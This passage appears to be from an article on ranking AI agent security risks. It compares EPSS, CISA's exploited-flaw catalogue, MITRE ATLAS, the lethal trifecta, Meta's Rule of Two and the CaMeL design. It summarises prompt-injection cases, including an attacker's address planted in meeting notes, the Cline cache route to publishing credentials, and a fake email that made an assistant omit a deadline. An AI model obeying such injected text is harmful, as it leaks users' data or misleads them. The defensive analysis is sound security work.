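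The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw anywhere in the world in the next 30 days. If a company has 200 flaws at 1% each, it should expect attackers to use about two of them somewhere that month, though not necessarily against the company. A single flaw at 90% would deserve attention before any of the 200. But the estimate doesn't account for a company's own systems, and it can stay high after a repair, as EchoLeak's did.

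CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws based on evidence of exploitation rather than predictions. To be listed, a flaw also needs a CVE number and a clear remedy. A 2021 directive gave US civilian agencies deadlines for fixing listed flaws. The catalogue is much shorter than the full list of CVEs, and defenders can justify an urgent repair to a manager by pointing to evidence that attackers have already used the flaw. Because flaws are added only after they are exploited, the catalogue lags behind attackers, as it did with the 2026 Langflow flaw.

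A company could combine the three methods by fixing catalogued flaws first, then those with a high EPSS probability, and ranking the rest by severity. But all three cover only flaws with a CVE entry. They would have missed OpenClaw's open control panels, and they would also miss a company giving its own agent too many permissions, such as the ability to email the customer list to strangers.

ATLAS helps with some of this because its techniques don't need CVE numbers. Cunningham and Dotter say that its filter for evidence levels lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". A team could list the techniques that might work on its systems, test its defences against the realized ones first, and then test against those that researchers have only demonstrated. This works better for planning tests and monitoring than for scheduling repairs, because MITRE counts a technique as realized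 after a single incident. The filter therefore doesn't distinguish a technique used once in 2023 from one used every day. Chokepoint analysis is meant to show how many exploit paths a repair would block, but so far its results depend heavily on the choice of cases.

### Limits on what an agent may combine

All these methods rank attacks or flaws. Defenders can also assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and look for the agents where it would do the most damage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP now recommends this as the most effective answer to prompt injection. Lambros similarly says of his own ranking that limiting what a model can reach helps whether prompt injection belongs first or twelfth.

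Defenders can use Willison's lethal trifecta to check each agent quickly. If an agent can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out, the team can remove the ability that users would miss least. For example, an assistant that summarises a mailbox may not need to load images from outside servers. Teams can use this check even if there is no CVE and no one has been attacked. But it only covers data theft, and an agent can also do harm without sending data out, such as by deleting a user's work.

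Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last question. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably recognise and refuse injections.

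Willison welcomed the rule but objected that the original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. An agent with both can do harm without access to private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". In Cline's case, a developer who removed the agent's key for using Claude, the only valuable secret it could reach directly, might have thought the agent now satisfied the rule. The attacker could still have reached the publishing credentials through the shared cache. To apply the rule properly, a team has to know everything an agent can affect, including files that other programs will trust later.

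*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that is meant to keep all three properties and control how they interact. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the notes and extracts the name and address. An ordinary program runs the steps and tracks where each value came from.

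If an attacker has put his own address in the notes, the model that reads them may well return it. But the program records that the address came from a document outsiders can edit, so a rule can forbid sending a confidential file there or require the user's approval. The attacker can't add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the notes.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks that the undefended system could do. For many companies the protection would be worth that loss, but some kinds of task are affected more than others. A fixed plan suits "send Bob the document" much better than "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the agent can't know the steps until it has read the messages.

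Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules about which data may go where. If the rules are too strict, users will have to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker who only wants the assistant to give a false summary. In the Gray Swan competition, the fake marketing email got an assistant to leave out a message about a contract deadline, and CaMeL might not have prevented that.

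### One company, three orders

Suppose a company with 300 employees runs three AI systems. An email assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send messages. A coding agent reads bug reports from the public and runs commands on the machine that builds the company's product. A workflow server, which someone in marketing set up for a trial, is open to the internet and still has the 2025 Langflow flaw from CISA's catalogue.

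| System | By OWASP's 2026 list | By past exploitation | By the Rule of Two, then possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Workflow server | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both agents are open to prompt injection, the top risk on OWASP's list. The email assistant comes first because the second risk, disclosure of sensitive information, also fits it best. The server's flaw is in third-party software, so the closest entry is supply chain, which is fourth.

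Ranking by past exploitation reverses the order. Attackers are known to have used the server's flaw. Cline is one well-documented attack through a coding agent, and no attack like EchoLeak has a known victim.

Both agents break the Rule of Two, which doesn't rank them. The coding agent goes first because an attacker who controls it might reach every customer through the next release, while the email assistant exposes one company's documents. The server comes last only because the rule is about agents and an attacker can run code on the server without going through one, which is a bad reason to leave it open.

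#### Past attacks or foreseeable harm?

Defenders have reason to prioritise by past exploitation, because attackers tend to repeat what works and most published flaws are never exploited. This also keeps a company from spending on threats because they are fashionable. A company that believed Gartner's 2020 forecast might have spent heavily on defences against adversarial examples while phishers kept blurring logos. Foreseeable harm has no natural limit, because a good researcher can always describe another disaster, and companies that sell defences have an interest in promoting it.

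The record of past attacks is weakest for those that customers can't see, like EchoLeak. It also doesn't help the first victims of a new kind of attack. Cline could not have found an earlier case quite like its own, but anyone who read its settings could have seen what might happen. Companies also set an agent's permissions when they build it, and taking them away two years later, when 300 people depend on them, is much harder.

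Past exploitation seems the better guide to which updates to install first. There are too many updates to treat each as urgent, the evidence about them is fairly good, and a company can change the order next week. Foreseeable harm is the better guide for permissions, because evidence about them arrives late and decisions are hard to reverse. To decide whether to work on updates or permissions first, the company has to consider what each repair costs.

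| System | Chance of a serious attack in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Hours to repair | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow server | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Coding agent | 4% | $5 million | $200,000 | 3 | $67,000 |
| Email assistant | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | 60 | $670 |

These figures are invented, and they assume that each repair removes the whole risk. The coding agent comes first if its chance of being attacked is 4%, but the server comes first if that chance is below 3%. One well-documented precedent isn't enough to tell whether the chance is 2% or 4%. The two repairs take only five hours together, though, so the order matters little. The company should probably start with the server, because people constantly scan the internet for such machines.

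The email assistant stays last even if the true chance of an attack is ten times higher, because its repair takes so long. The repair is still worth paying for if the chance of losing $2 million is above 0.3% a year, since 60 hours at $100 an hour cost $6,000. Until the repair is done, the company can require approval before the assistant sends anything to an outside address.
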